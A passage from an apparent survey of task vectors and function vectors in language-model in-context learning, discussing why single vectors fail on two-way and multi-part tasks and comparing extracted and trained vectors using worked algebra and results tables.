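For letters, the vector usually produces the right letter but doesn't determine its case. A vector that always mapped in the same direction, or in a random one, would be right about half as often as the one-way vectors, which would give 48% for letters, 39% for French, 48% for "-ing" forms and 47% for past tenses. The actual scores are within 14 points of these.

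But prompting has the same problem on some of these tasks. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-7B converts verbs to and from the past tense almost perfectly in either direction alone, but it reaches only 52% when the directions are mixed, close to the roughly 49% it would get by guessing the direction. The vector's 33% on this task is therefore weak evidence of a limit specific to vectors. Prompting has a milder version of this problem on the French task. The letter and "-ing" tasks are the best evidence of such a limit, since prompting still works well on both while the vector scores 40 to 55 points below its one-way results.

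### One example blended from ten

Dong and colleagues explain these failures with the conjecture that a task vector acts as a single worked example, made by blending the examples in the prompt. They first called this the linear combination conjecture and later renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations".

The argument is based on a simplified transformer with linear attention. An ordinary attention head scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips the conversion and uses the scores directly. The model also has no feed-forward layers, which makes it possible to work out what training leads to.

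Write each example as a pair of vectors, x(i) for the input and y(i) for the answer, and write q for the query. Leaving out constant factors, the simplest such model predicts:

prediction = sum of (x(i)·q) y(i) = W q, where W = sum of y(i) x(i)ᵀ

Each example contributes its answer, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. With enough different examples, the matrix W can represent a complicated mapping.

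When the prompts have an arrow between each input and its answer, training can lead to a first layer that collects a weighted blend of all the examples at the arrow:

x̄ = sum of β(i) x(i)

ȳ = sum of β(i) y(i)

Suppose someone now copies this arrow's state into a prompt with no examples. The blend is the only example left, so the model predicts:

prediction = (x̄·q) ȳ = W′ q, where W′ = ȳ x̄ᵀ

The query affects only the number x̄·q, so the prediction always lies along ȳ, in the same or the opposite direction. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so W′ has rank one.

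The evidence for the blending itself is fairly good. In small linear-attention models that Dong and colleagues trained on random linear tasks, an injected task vector worked about as well as one real example. But they tested only rank-one tasks, where one example is already very informative, so the result doesn't show whether injection fails on harder tasks. They also traced which tokens influence which others in real language models, and found a pattern resembling the weighted sum just before the layer where injection works best. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from real models. They inserted weighted sums of one-example vectors into queries without examples, and recovered most of the original function vectors' effect.

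The conjecture could also explain why some vectors decode to likely answers, such as the capitals that Todd and colleagues found. A blended example contains a blend of the answers, so decoding it would produce a few of them. The conjecture fits less well with Hendel and colleagues' French-to-English vector, which decoded to "English" and "translate", words that describe the task and probably weren't among the answers in the examples.

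### Why a rank-one matrix can't swap two vectors

Suppose a rank-one matrix W has to send x to y and also y back to x, where neither vector is zero. Every output of W is a multiple of one vector. Since both x and y are outputs, y = cx for some number c. It follows that:

x = W y = c W x = c y = c² x

So c² = 1, which means y = x or y = −x. Both cases are possible. For x = (2, 1) and y = (−2, −1), the matrix with rows (−0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.2) sends each vector to the other.

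If "a" is (1, 0) and "A" is (0, 1), the two vectors are neither equal nor opposite. If the model keeps a separate matrix for each of the examples "a → A" and "A → a", the sum of these matrices has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). This sum has rank two and swaps the letters.

If the model instead blends the two examples equally, x̄ and ȳ are both (0.5, 0.5). The prediction is then (0.25, 0.25) whether the input is "a" or "A", which is equally close to both letters. This resembles the result in Llama-7B, where the vector preserved the letter but lost its case.

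Unequal weights make only one direction of the mapping correct. With 80% of the weight on "a → A", x̄ = (0.8, 0.2) and ȳ = (0.2, 0.8). The prediction for "a" is (0.16, 0.64), which is correctly closer to "A". The prediction for "A" is (0.04, 0.16), which is also closer to "A", although it should be closer to "a".

Dong and colleagues see the two exceptions in their table as support for this result. Copying is the case y = x, and antonyms would be the case y = −x if words with opposite meanings had opposite vectors.

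### The rank limit rules out too much

Taken literally, the same argument would also rule out the one-way tasks. If every prediction lies along ȳ, a single vector can't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because those answers point in different directions. *The Rank the Task Demands* (2026), a paper on matrices used as memories, proves that a matrix needs a rank of at least K to store K independent pairs exactly. Capitalizing the alphabet would then take a rank of 26 if the letters have independent representations, yet one vector does it with 91% accuracy.

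The exceptions have the same problem. Under the proposition, a rank-one matrix can copy one letter, but copying 26 independent letters also requires rank 26. For antonyms, one rank-one matrix could handle both happy–sad and big–small only if all four words lay on a single line through the origin. The high scores on these tasks therefore can't be evidence that the vector acts as a rank-one matrix.

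Real models probably manage the one-way tasks because they learned the letter pairs in training. In the linear model, each task is a new random mapping, so the examples have to supply all the information about it. Llama-7B has already learned that "a" goes with "A", so a vector only has to specify which relation to use. Its feed-forward layers, which the theory leaves out, can also help. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) similarly argues that linear attention in general can learn only the linear part of a nonlinear task from examples, and that the surrounding layers have to supply any other part.

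*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) found that a task vector's effect travels through the later layers in a largely linear way, even though those layers are nonlinear. This seems to favor the linear theory, but it concerns how the output depends on the vector, not how it depends on the query. The effect could be M(q)·v, where v is the vector and the matrix M(q) is different for every query q. Doubling v would then double its effect for any given query, and the model could still give 26 different answers to 26 letters.

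Even in a linear model, a rank-one matrix can swap case if the model adds the matrix's output to the query's representation, as transformer layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Let the first entry of a vector identify the letter and the second its case, so that "a" is (3, 1), "A" is (3, −1), "b" is (5, 1) and "B" is (5, −1). The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, −2) has rank one. Applied to "a", it gives (0, −2), and adding this to "a" gives "A". Applied to "A", it gives (0, 2), and adding this to "A" gives "a". The same matrix also swaps "b" and "B".

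Averaging the examples would still fail here. The change from "a" to "A" is (0, −2) and the change from "A" to "a" is (0, 2), so the average change is (0, 0). Adding it would leave both letters unchanged, although a rank-one matrix could perform the task.

### Averaging two opposed tasks

A simpler explanation, which needs no assumption about rank, is that the vector from a two-way prompt lies between the vectors for the two directions and doesn't determine which direction to use. This fits the intermediate vectors that Xiong and colleagues extracted from mixed prompts. In the letter task, a "to lowercase" signal would turn "D" into "d", and a "to uppercase" signal would leave it as "D". If both signals are equally strong, the model should produce the right letter in an unpredictable case, as Llama-7B did.

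Wang and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which averaging causes this kind of indecision with ordinary softmax attention instead of linear attention. The model allows almost any smooth nonlinear function after the attention. There are two tasks, and the answer is always 1 or −1. Training penalizes wrong answers, large vectors and outputs that change too sharply with the vector. Wang and colleagues prove that any best solution that beats chance gives the two tasks opposite vectors, u and −u, and that the output changes linearly between them. The average of the two vectors is zero, so for any query on which the tasks disagree, the output is also zero and favors neither answer.

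This model includes only two tasks, so we can't use it to determine whether a language model might learn "swap the case" as a third task with its own vector. A large model's training data could include enough case swapping in code for it to do so. Llama-7B evidently represents the combined rule somehow, since it answers every two-way letter prompt correctly when the examples are present, but the extracted vector doesn't capture that rule.

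Averaging also explains the exceptions more naturally than the rank argument does. "Happy → sad" and "sad → happy" both map a word to its opposite, so blending them combines two signals for the same task. Copying works for the same reason. Neither explanation depends on whether "happy" and "sad" have opposite representations.

In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) tested GPT-2 models on nine tasks from Dong and colleagues, testing each direction separately, and found that antonyms were one of the hardest tasks for a vector. In the 812-million-parameter version, even a trained single vector reached only 42% on antonyms, its lowest score on any task, while a prompt with ten examples reached 70%. Jhingran also trained a small network that computes a different update for each query, using the query's state and a summary of the examples. The network matched prompting on present-to-past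 verbs, at 82%, but reached only 30% on antonyms.

Jhingran concludes that a vector extracted from a prompt can capture rules such as adding "-ed", but not arbitrary pairs of words. That claim is too general, because country–capital pairs are just as arbitrary and Todd and colleagues' vectors worked well on them in GPT-J. These GPT-2 models are also small and old, and task vectors extracted in the usual way scored no more than 10% on any task. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that antonyms are easy because y = −x.

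The failure may also come from the way researchers extract the vector. When the examples are in the prompt, the model can use the query "D" at the final arrow to pick out the examples with uppercase inputs. But the task vector comes from a run with a different query. If that query was "f", the model may have prepared to produce an uppercase letter, which is wrong for "D". With letters chosen at random, the two queries would differ in case about half the time, which could produce a score near 50% even without averaging.

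How plausible this is depends on how much the query affects the vector. The linear theory assumes that attention favors examples that resemble the query, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it usually favors unambiguous ones. But for capitalization, the query had a large effect on which examples the heads attended to. A simple control would be to extract the vector using a query in the same case as the test query. If accuracy rose above 90%, a single vector could evidently carry either direction, and the problem would be choosing the direction before seeing the query.

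Another experiment could separate the effect of averaging from that of the rank limit by mixing country-capital pairs with verb-past-tense pairs in one prompt. This mapping needs a high rank, so the linear theory predicts that one vector will fail. But a blend of the two signals might work, because "Egypt" has no past tense and "walk" has no capital. In the two-way tasks, by contrast, the wrong direction usually does have an answer, which is to repeat the input.

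### Adding several vectors to a few-shot prompt

If one vector acts as one example, several vectors should act as several examples and allow a higher rank. Dong and colleagues tested this with prompts that still contained a few examples. Their new method replaces the state of every arrow, each with a vector from a different ten-example prompt, whereas the ordinary method replaces only the state of the last arrow. A prompt with four examples has five arrows, counting the one after the query, so it receives five vectors.

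The table shows average accuracy on the two-way tasks in Llama-13B.

| Examples in the prompt | No vector | One vector | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.27% | 50.67% | – |
| 1 | 44.76% | 60.44% | 61.78% |
| 2 | 56.49% | 62.44% | 64.49% |
| 3 | 62.18% | 66.53% | 68.13% |
| 4 | 67.16% | 70.44% | 72.53% |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 points. At four examples, the standard deviations over five trials are 1.35 points for one vector and 0.94 for several, so a single comparison like this could be partly luck. But several vectors also did better than one in all four comparisons in Pythia-12B, though by less than a point each time.

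The extra vectors close less than a tenth of the gap between the two-way tasks and the one-way grammar tasks (a group that also includes antonyms). With four examples and one vector, Llama-13B scores 92.76% on the one-way group, about 22 points above its two-way average. Adding four examples helps much more than adding vectors, raising the one-vector score by almost 20 points. Because those examples stay in the prompt, the experiment doesn't test whether several vectors could carry a two-way task by themselves.

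Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the order in which a transformer reads. Only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, so its state has the most influence on the answer, which the linear theory doesn't account for. Experiments by Hendel and colleagues support this explanation, because replacing only the last arrow's state was usually enough to override a prompt's examples.

The choice of vectors may matter too, because they all come from prompts that mix both directions and may be nearly the same blend. In the example with "a" as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1), the equal blend gives a matrix whose entries are all 0.25. Adding five of these matrices makes every entry 1.25, but the result still has rank one and gives "a" and "A" the same answer. In the linear theory, additional vectors help only if they differ from each other. They may be more useful for tasks with distinct parts,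 for which *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) found separate vectors.

The theory suggests that two vectors would work better for two-way tasks, one from "a → A" prompts and one from "A → a" prompts. In the linear model, these would add up to the rank-two matrix that swaps the letters correctly. Llama-7B does well with each vector alone, so placing one at each of two arrows in a prompt without real examples would test whether the model can use the query to apply the right one.

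## Everyday tasks and structured outputs that need several vectors

Swapping a letter's case is hard for a single vector and produces only one letter, but many ordinary requests need a longer answer, such as a rewritten sentence, a sorted list or a few details extracted from a description. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that research on function vectors has mostly covered single-token answers and tasks that are easy to infer from examples. Tikhonov and colleagues tested task vectors on 3,096 everyday tasks, compared with the 18 in Hendel and colleagues' main experiment. One vector was enough for some tasks, but those with several parts seemed to need a separate vector for each part.

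### How they built and scored the tasks

The tasks come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample inputs and outputs, generated by an OpenAI model. Tikhonov and colleagues used a Qwen model to keep only the instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs with checkable answers. "What is the largest city on this continent?" failed because there are too few continents, and a request for a good restaurant near an address failed because the answer depends on taste and current information. Two Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input–output pairs for each remaining instruction.

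For each trial, the researchers built a prompt from six complete pairs and a seventh input with no answer, leaving out the written instruction. They extracted a task vector from the prompt's last arrow and inserted it after a new input, as Hendel and colleagues did. They ran ten trials per task and let the model generate a full answer each time.

Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, so a language model judged the outputs. It gave each output separate scores from 0 to 10 for correctness and for format, meaning whether the output was the kind of answer the task required. One person also scored 50 of the outputs and agreed closely with the model. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for format and 0.85 for correctness.

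To choose a layer, Tikhonov and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 of the tasks. Layer 15 of 32 worked best, but average correctness there was only about 2.8 out of 10. In Qwen-3-8B, which they added in the published version of the study, the best layer was 24 of 36. Tasks that began with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" improved sharply near the best layer, while "edit" and "describe" tasks scored about the same at every layer. The main comparison used one layer per model for every task, so it probably underestimates vectors that work best at other layers.

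### Which tasks one vector can handle

A low score doesn't show that a vector failed, because the model may be unable to do the task even with examples. A high score can also mislead if the model does well without any help. Tikhonov and colleagues therefore plotted two differences in correctness for each task:

gain = score with the vector − score without it

shortfall = score with examples in the prompt − score with the vector

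A vector works well if the gain is large and the shortfall is small, as in the first three tasks in the table. The last two are failures because the model does them from examples but not from the vector.

| Task | Input | With the vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future. | Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines […] | Le roman explore les complexités des relations humaines […] |
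| Choose technology, business, travel or sports | World Cup football results | Sports | Sports |
| Make imperative | It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Save water. |
| Categorize each item | Banana, Pen, Shark | The same three items, listed in three different orders | Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal |
| Tag parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | The same sentence, without tags | We (pronoun) love (verb) to (adverb) […] |

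The French sentence is more impressive than a one-word translation because inserting the vector once, before the first word, was enough to produce the whole sentence. Todd and colleagues added their vector again at every new token, which left open whether the repetition kept the text in French. The only mistake in the French sentence is that "the novel" became "this book".

Tikhonov and colleagues describe the successful tasks as single-step and the failed ones as multi-step. The pattern was similar in Qwen-3-8B, where vectors could change a text's point of view or turn a statement into a question, but could not sort lists or match items to their attributes. The distinction is useful but imprecise, since translating a sentence also takes many decisions.

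The two failures in the table suggest a more specific explanation. Both correct answers begin by repeating the input, and so do the vector's outputs, so their first words, "Banana" and "We", are correct. The outputs go wrong at the next step, when the model should write a colon and a category, or a tag in parentheses. The text by then looks like the start of a copied list or sentence, and nothing in it indicates that labels should follow. In the translation, by contrast, the words "Ce livre" already make more French likely. A single vector may therefore work for a long answer if the beginning of the answer makes the rest of the task clear.

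Dong and colleagues' rank-one limit concerns how a query maps to one answer. It doesn't cover what happens between the first and second words of an answer, so it doesn't explain these failures.

### Getting the format right but not the answer

With task vectors, format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may encode that it has to choose from a set of classes, but not what each class means. But the scoring rules alone produce some of this gap. Any label in a classification task, even a wrong one, earns a high format score, so a model that guessed among the four news topics would score well on format and badly on correctness. Correct answers in the wrong format are much rarer.

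Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested correctness separately from format. They used eight classification tasks, such as identifying a review's sentiment or an article's topic, and let the model choose only among the valid labels. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% accuracy without examples and 82.7% with 30 examples. Hendel and colleagues' method reached 70.8%, recovering 38% of the gain from examples, and Todd and colleagues' reached 66.8%, recovering 17%. These vectors carry some information about which label is correct, but much less than the examples do. In Hendel and colleagues' own tests, where the model could write anything, their vectors recovered much more of the gain. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but part of the earlier success probably came from getting the model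 to give the right kind of answer.

Attention heads offer a possible reason for the difference. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, gave every head two scores:

recognition score = |P·a|

learning score = mean of a·(w(correct) − w(wrong)) / |P·a|

Here a is the head's output, and w(label) is the vector the decoder uses to score a label. P projects the output onto the space spanned by all the label vectors, and the mean is over the wrong labels. A head with a high recognition score makes the labels in general more likely, while one with a high learning score raises the correct label relative to the others.

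They then removed the top 3% of heads of each type from Llama-3-8B, with examples in the prompt. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered that share by about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%. A model can evidently lose much of its ability to pick the correct label and still answer with valid ones.

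When Yang, Cho and Inoue added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples, recognition heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, while learning heads helped less. This is roughly what we should expect from a vector that combines many queries. A learning head pushes toward "positive" on a positive review and toward "negative" on a negative one, so summing over both kinds of review cancels much of the push. Both kinds still contribute to the signal that the answer is one of these two words. The correct choice then has to come from the new query and the later layers.

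The result was different for longer answers. When the task was to write a short movie review with a given sentiment, a vector from the learning heads led to much higher ratings than one from the recognition heads. Reviews have no short list of valid labels, so recognizing labels is less useful.

### Turning car descriptions into JSON

To study a task with clearly separate parts, Tikhonov and colleagues generated car advertisements and had Llama-3-8B extract three details from each. The output had to be in JSON, a text format that gives each value a name. For an advertisement for a gray Mercedes in Vancouver, it should be:

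> {"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}

The prompt contained seven advertisements, each paired with JSON that had the same three keys in the same order. The last example described a green car in Berlin. The researchers then ran the model on a new advertisement without examples. At each step of its output, they replaced the layer-15 state of the current token with a state from the last example's JSON, trying every position in turn.

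The state of the colon before "green" made the model write "gray", the new car's color. That color appears only in the new advertisement, so the state did not simply carry over the old answer. The state of the colon before "Berlin" produced the first piece of "Vancouver", and that of the colon before the old model name produced the first piece of "AMG GT". None of these three states worked in another's place. The arrow's state, which is the ordinary task vector, produced no correct token at any position, not even the opening brace.

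That test used a single advertisement. The next measured the probability of the correct next token across 100 pairs of prompts and new advertisements, under three conditions: no intervention, one task vector inserted at the arrow, and a state inserted just before each prediction, taken from the matching position in the example's JSON.

| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Matching state at each step |
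|---|---|---|---|
| "color" (key) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's color | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" (key) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" (key) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector changes no probability by more than 0.01, while the matching states raise all six. Without any vector, the model gives the correct city a probability of 0.54, although it almost never writes the key "city" on its own. Each prediction must therefore have started from the correct text up to that point, which is easier than writing the whole object. The matching states help a lot, but they don't make the model reliable. Multiplying the six probabilities in the last column gives a rough estimate of 12% for getting all six tokens right in one randomly sampled output.

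The three keys are weak evidence for separate task vectors. They are the same in every example, so the state before "color" may already encode "color" as the next word, and inserting it would then just copy the answer. The values are much better evidence because they change with each car. Color is the clearest case, with its probability rising from 0.02 to 0.61. For the city and the car's model name, the preceding text already largely indicates the task without a vector.

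A developer who wanted this exact JSON could also write the keys into the output and let the model fill in only the values. That would need only three vectors, two of which would improve on a fairly good baseline.

### Is the information missing from the vector, or just unusable?

Tikhonov and colleagues consider two reasons why a single vector might fail. The vector might contain everything the task requires but be too noisy for the model to use, or some of the information might be stored elsewhere. They favor the second explanation because states from later positions work where the arrow's state does not.

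The JSON experiment shows that the later states contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the arrow's state lacks it. The researchers didn't try to reduce noise in the arrow's state, for example by averaging it over many prompts or by selecting attention heads as Todd and colleagues do. They also didn't train a classifier to check whether the arrow's state reveals which fields the output needs.

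The comparison also favors the matching states, because the researchers insert them right before each prediction. They insert the ordinary vector only once, at the arrow, and every measured prediction comes at least one token later. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) proves that a vector added to the prompt at one layer can act only through later layers. A vector inserted at the arrow in layer 15 can therefore influence the word "city" directly only if later layers attend to the arrow while processing the comma before "city". The first output token depends much more directly on the vector, but the 100-pair test didn't measure that token.

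In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer comparison in six Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Some of their tasks required a different operation on each word in a list. For example, "upper, Greece, artists" should become "lower, Athens, artistes", where the first word is replaced by its antonym, the second by its capital and the third by its French translation. A task vector taken from the colon before the answer usually triggered only the first operation.

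They then inserted states at the commas between the answers. States taken from the colon produced the correct next answer at most 0.4% of the time, so the ordinary vector fails even when inserted directly before that answer. States from the matching commas in the examples succeeded 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy on later answers was at most 1.6%, so their effect ended quickly.

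Vectors from the matching commas still did worse than task vectors did when each operation was tested on its own. Li and colleagues suggest that the model needs information from both the colon and the comma. Inserting vectors from both would test this.

They also found that a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from the states of nearly all the formatting tokens, including the letter "Q". But inserting most of these states into a new prompt didn't make the model do the task. The colon's state in a mixed task also differed from its state when the first operation appeared alone, although both produced the same first answer. The difference might come from the other words in the examples, or it might encode the later operations in a form that the model can't use from that position. So perhaps neither of Tikhonov and colleagues' explanations is quite right, because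 information can be present and fairly easy to read without causing the behavior.

A model might not put the whole task into one state, because it can attend to the examples in the prompt before writing each word. It doesn't need to store instructions for the third word before writing the first. It needs a complete summary only when researchers remove the examples.

Whether one vector is enough depends on more than the length of the answer. When the same operation applied to every word, as in finding three antonyms, one vector could sometimes produce the whole list. Counting the colors in "snake, gold, indigo" requires only a one-word answer, "two", but the task vector recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy in all three Gemma models, even with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results that a single state doesn't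 capture.

### What a matching state might contain

Besides the instruction to extract one detail, a state from inside the JSON can also encode that the model is inside quotation marks, that colors are in lowercase, or that this is the second of three fields. Because the fields always came in the same order, the state at the second colon could encode "give the city" or "give whatever comes second". Reordering the fields in the source examples would distinguish these possibilities. If a state from a prompt with the city last still produced the city in the second position, it would encode the field rather than its position.

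Tikhonov and colleagues' chart marks only whether each prediction was correct, so it doesn't show what the model wrote when a state in the wrong place led to an error. Those predictions could be cities, punctuation or anything else. If the state from the city colon made the model write "Vancouver" as the color, that would be strong evidence for a portable "name the city" vector.

All the JSON results come from Llama-3-8B at layer 15 and from one invented format. Li and colleagues' comma results make it much less likely that only this setup needs several states. But their lists, like the JSON, have clear boundaries between the parts. Ordinary prose often lacks these, so it would be hard to decide where a second vector should go in an essay or an email. Adding the vectors together at the start wouldn't solve this, since a sum doesn't record which part comes first.

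### Using a vector throughout a longer answer

Inserting a vector at every token avoids having to choose positions, but a vector made for the first token may be wrong for later ones. Kwon and colleagues tested this with a vector that depends on the model's current state:

v = W·h

Here h is the state at the final layer, and W is a matrix fitted to predict how examples in the prompt would change that state. W was fitted on the states before either the first output token or every output token, and was applied either once or at every step. The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B on English-to-French translation, news summaries and grade-school math problems with written reasoning.

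Fitting and applying W only at the first token improved translation and summaries, while fitting and applying it at every token improved math. But fitting W on the first token and applying it at every token did worse than no vector on all three tasks, evidently because the model needs a different change later in an answer than at the start. None of the four combinations did as well as examples in the prompt.

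*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), which studies medical report generation, describes a similar weakness of in-context vectors. A fixed vector makes the same change at every step, even if the report has drifted from the texts the vector came from. The paper's method instead trains a small network to compute a new change from the current state at each step. The network can respond to what the model has already written, but it is not a single vector that researchers can copy from one prompt and add to another.

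## Training a vector instead of extracting it

Most of the vectors described so far come from a model's activations on few-shot prompts. When such a vector fails, a better one may exist that the extraction method didn't find, which is an extraction failure. It's also possible that no single vector at that place in the model can make it do the task, which is a capacity failure.

When an extracted vector fails, training one can help show whether the extraction method caused the failure. Researchers freeze the model's weights and adjust the vector until the model's answers improve. If the trained vector succeeds, the extraction method was the problem. If it also fails, the result is less informative, because training can fail from too little data or poor settings.

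### Optimizing the vector itself

Yang et al. took the most direct approach. They add a vector θ to the state at the last token of a bare query and choose θ to minimize:

loss(θ) = −mean of log p(y | x, θ)

Here x is a query, y is its correct answer, and p is the probability the model gives to y with θ in place. The mean is over all training examples. An answer with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on the queries where the model gives the correct answer the lowest probability. Gradient descent changes all 4,096 entries of θ in small steps that lower the loss. The formula doesn't involve a few-shot prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model learns from examples in a prompt.

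The seven tasks were capital cities, antonyms, capitalizing a word's first letter, and four kinds of classification: the sentiment of movie reviews, the type of a question, and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. For antonyms, training used 240 word pairs, plus 160 more to decide when to stop. The table shows average accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

| Where the vector goes | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
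|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token after eight examples, layer 16 | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Prompting with eight examples and no vector gives slightly under 80%. A single vector at layer 16 can therefore do these tasks about as well as the eight-example prompt, so extracted vectors score low there because the extraction fails. Comparing them at layer 16 exaggerates the gap, since extracted vectors usually work best at earlier layers, but the trained vector also did better at every other layer.

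Yang et al. trained new vectors for each row of the table. The results show that training can find a good vector for almost any position, but they don't show that one vector works in all of them.

The comparison with prompting also favors training, because training uses hundreds of labeled examples while the prompt contains eight. Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. On movie reviews, a vector trained at the lowest layer reached 92.9%, while LoRA reached 91.6% with twice as many trainable parameters.

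The 51.4% shows why failed training proves little. That setup includes the last token at layer 16, so setting all the other vectors to zero would give the 83.5% in the first row, but training didn't find that solution. Yang et al. suspect that training so many vectors caused overfitting on the three word tasks.

### Giving each attention head its own weight

A function vector adds up a few heads with equal weight. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, instead trained a weight ω for every head in GPT-J:

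v(ℓ) = sum of ω(ℓ,j)·ā(ℓ,j) over the heads j in layer ℓ

As before, ā(ℓ,j) is a head's average output on prompts for the task. Each layer gets its own vector, which makes 28 vectors and 448 weights. The loss is again the negative log-probability of the correct answer, but on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers. These vectors can only recombine the heads' existing outputs, so if they beat a function vector, those outputs contained useful information that the original method didn't use. Part of the gain could also come from using every layer.

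The table compares methods on some of the 15 tasks. The scores include queries the model gets wrong even with examples.

| Task | Function vector, bare query | In-context vector, bare query | Trained weights, bare query | Trained weights, shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 35.2% | 46.4% | 53.5% | 65.6% |
| English–French | 23.4% | 40.2% | 53.5% | 75.4% |
| Product–company | 29.3% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
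| Synonym | 2.7% | 14.2% | 18.8% | 40.6% |
| Person–sport | 2.7% | 12.9% | 16.0% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 94.5% |
| Find the location in a sentence | 37.9% | 26.4% | 27.3% | 57.4% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 24.5% | 31.1% | 41.2% | 65.6% |

The trained weights had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was finding a location after a bare query, where the function vector did better. Because the examples are shuffled, the last column doesn't show how the method compares with ordinary prompting.

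Synonyms, sports and sentiment are three of the four tasks on which Todd and colleagues' vectors had very little effect in GPT-J, and they remain the weakest here on bare queries. Limited capacity is probably not the cause, because sentiment reaches 94.5% when the prompt contains shuffled examples. Those examples show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and the weights never had to supply that information during training. Yang et al. trained on bare queries and got 92.9% on sentiment. Their model is newer and their prompt ends in "Sentiment:", so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the training prompts are the problem.

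This method also takes much more compute. Saglam et al. trained for about 120,000 steps with 256 prompts each, or roughly 31 million prompts per task, while Yang et al. needed at most 1,000.

### Matching the predictions a prompt gives

Kwon and colleagues don't train on correct answers. They argue that a vector should make the model predict whatever it would predict with examples in the prompt, and they measure how far it falls short:

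discrepancy = mean over queries of KL(P with examples ‖ P with vector)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Existing extraction methods with lower discrepancy tended to have higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

Minimizing this quantity directly would take many training steps. Kwon and colleagues instead minimize the squared distance between the final-layer states with and without examples. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small discrepancy. One calculation on 256 unlabeled queries gives the best linear solution, the matrix W mentioned earlier, which turns the current state h into an update W·h.

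The table shows average accuracy on their eight classification tasks.

| Model | No vector | Function vector | Task vector | W·h | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 61.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 58.9% | 68.9% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 85.8% |

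The paper's headline improvement of 9.2% is for Llama 2 13B, the model with the largest gain. The average gain over the best earlier method across the five models is 5.7 points.

W·h is not a single vector, because it changes with every query. When Kwon and colleagues fitted one fixed vector to the same target in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from about 75% to 55.7%, which is worse than using no vector. Simple algebra explains why a fixed vector c is so limited at the final layer. The decoder scores each label as w(label)·h, so adding c gives:

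score(label) = w(label)·h + w(label)·c

The second term is the same for every query, so it can make "positive" more likely for all reviews but not for only the good ones. This capacity limit applies only at the end of the network. At layer 16, the remaining layers can still combine a fixed vector with the query. The 55.7% is below the limit, since c = 0 would score 63.5%. The fitting method minimizes distance rather than the number of wrong answers.

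Kwon and colleagues test mostly short outputs and list this as a limitation. In Llama 3.1 8B, W·h recovers 62% of the gain from examples on classification. On longer outputs, the best of their four variants recovers 29% for translation, 24% for news summaries and 23% for math problems.

Yang et al. tried one task with longer answers, in which the model chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later. The trained vector produced the short-sighted choice more reliably than examples did. But the ratings only reflected which option the model chose, so the task provides little evidence about long or structured answers.

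### Training a model to form the vector

A model can also do a task well from examples without storing the task in any single state. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes this in small transformers trained from scratch. One task was linear regression, where each prompt pairs inputs x with answers w·x, and the model must work out the six hidden numbers in w. In ordinary models with eight layers, extracted vectors did hardly better than guessing, although the models could learn from the examples.

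The researchers then trained new models with a second term in the loss:

loss = error with examples + error on a bare query with the state from layer ℓ inserted

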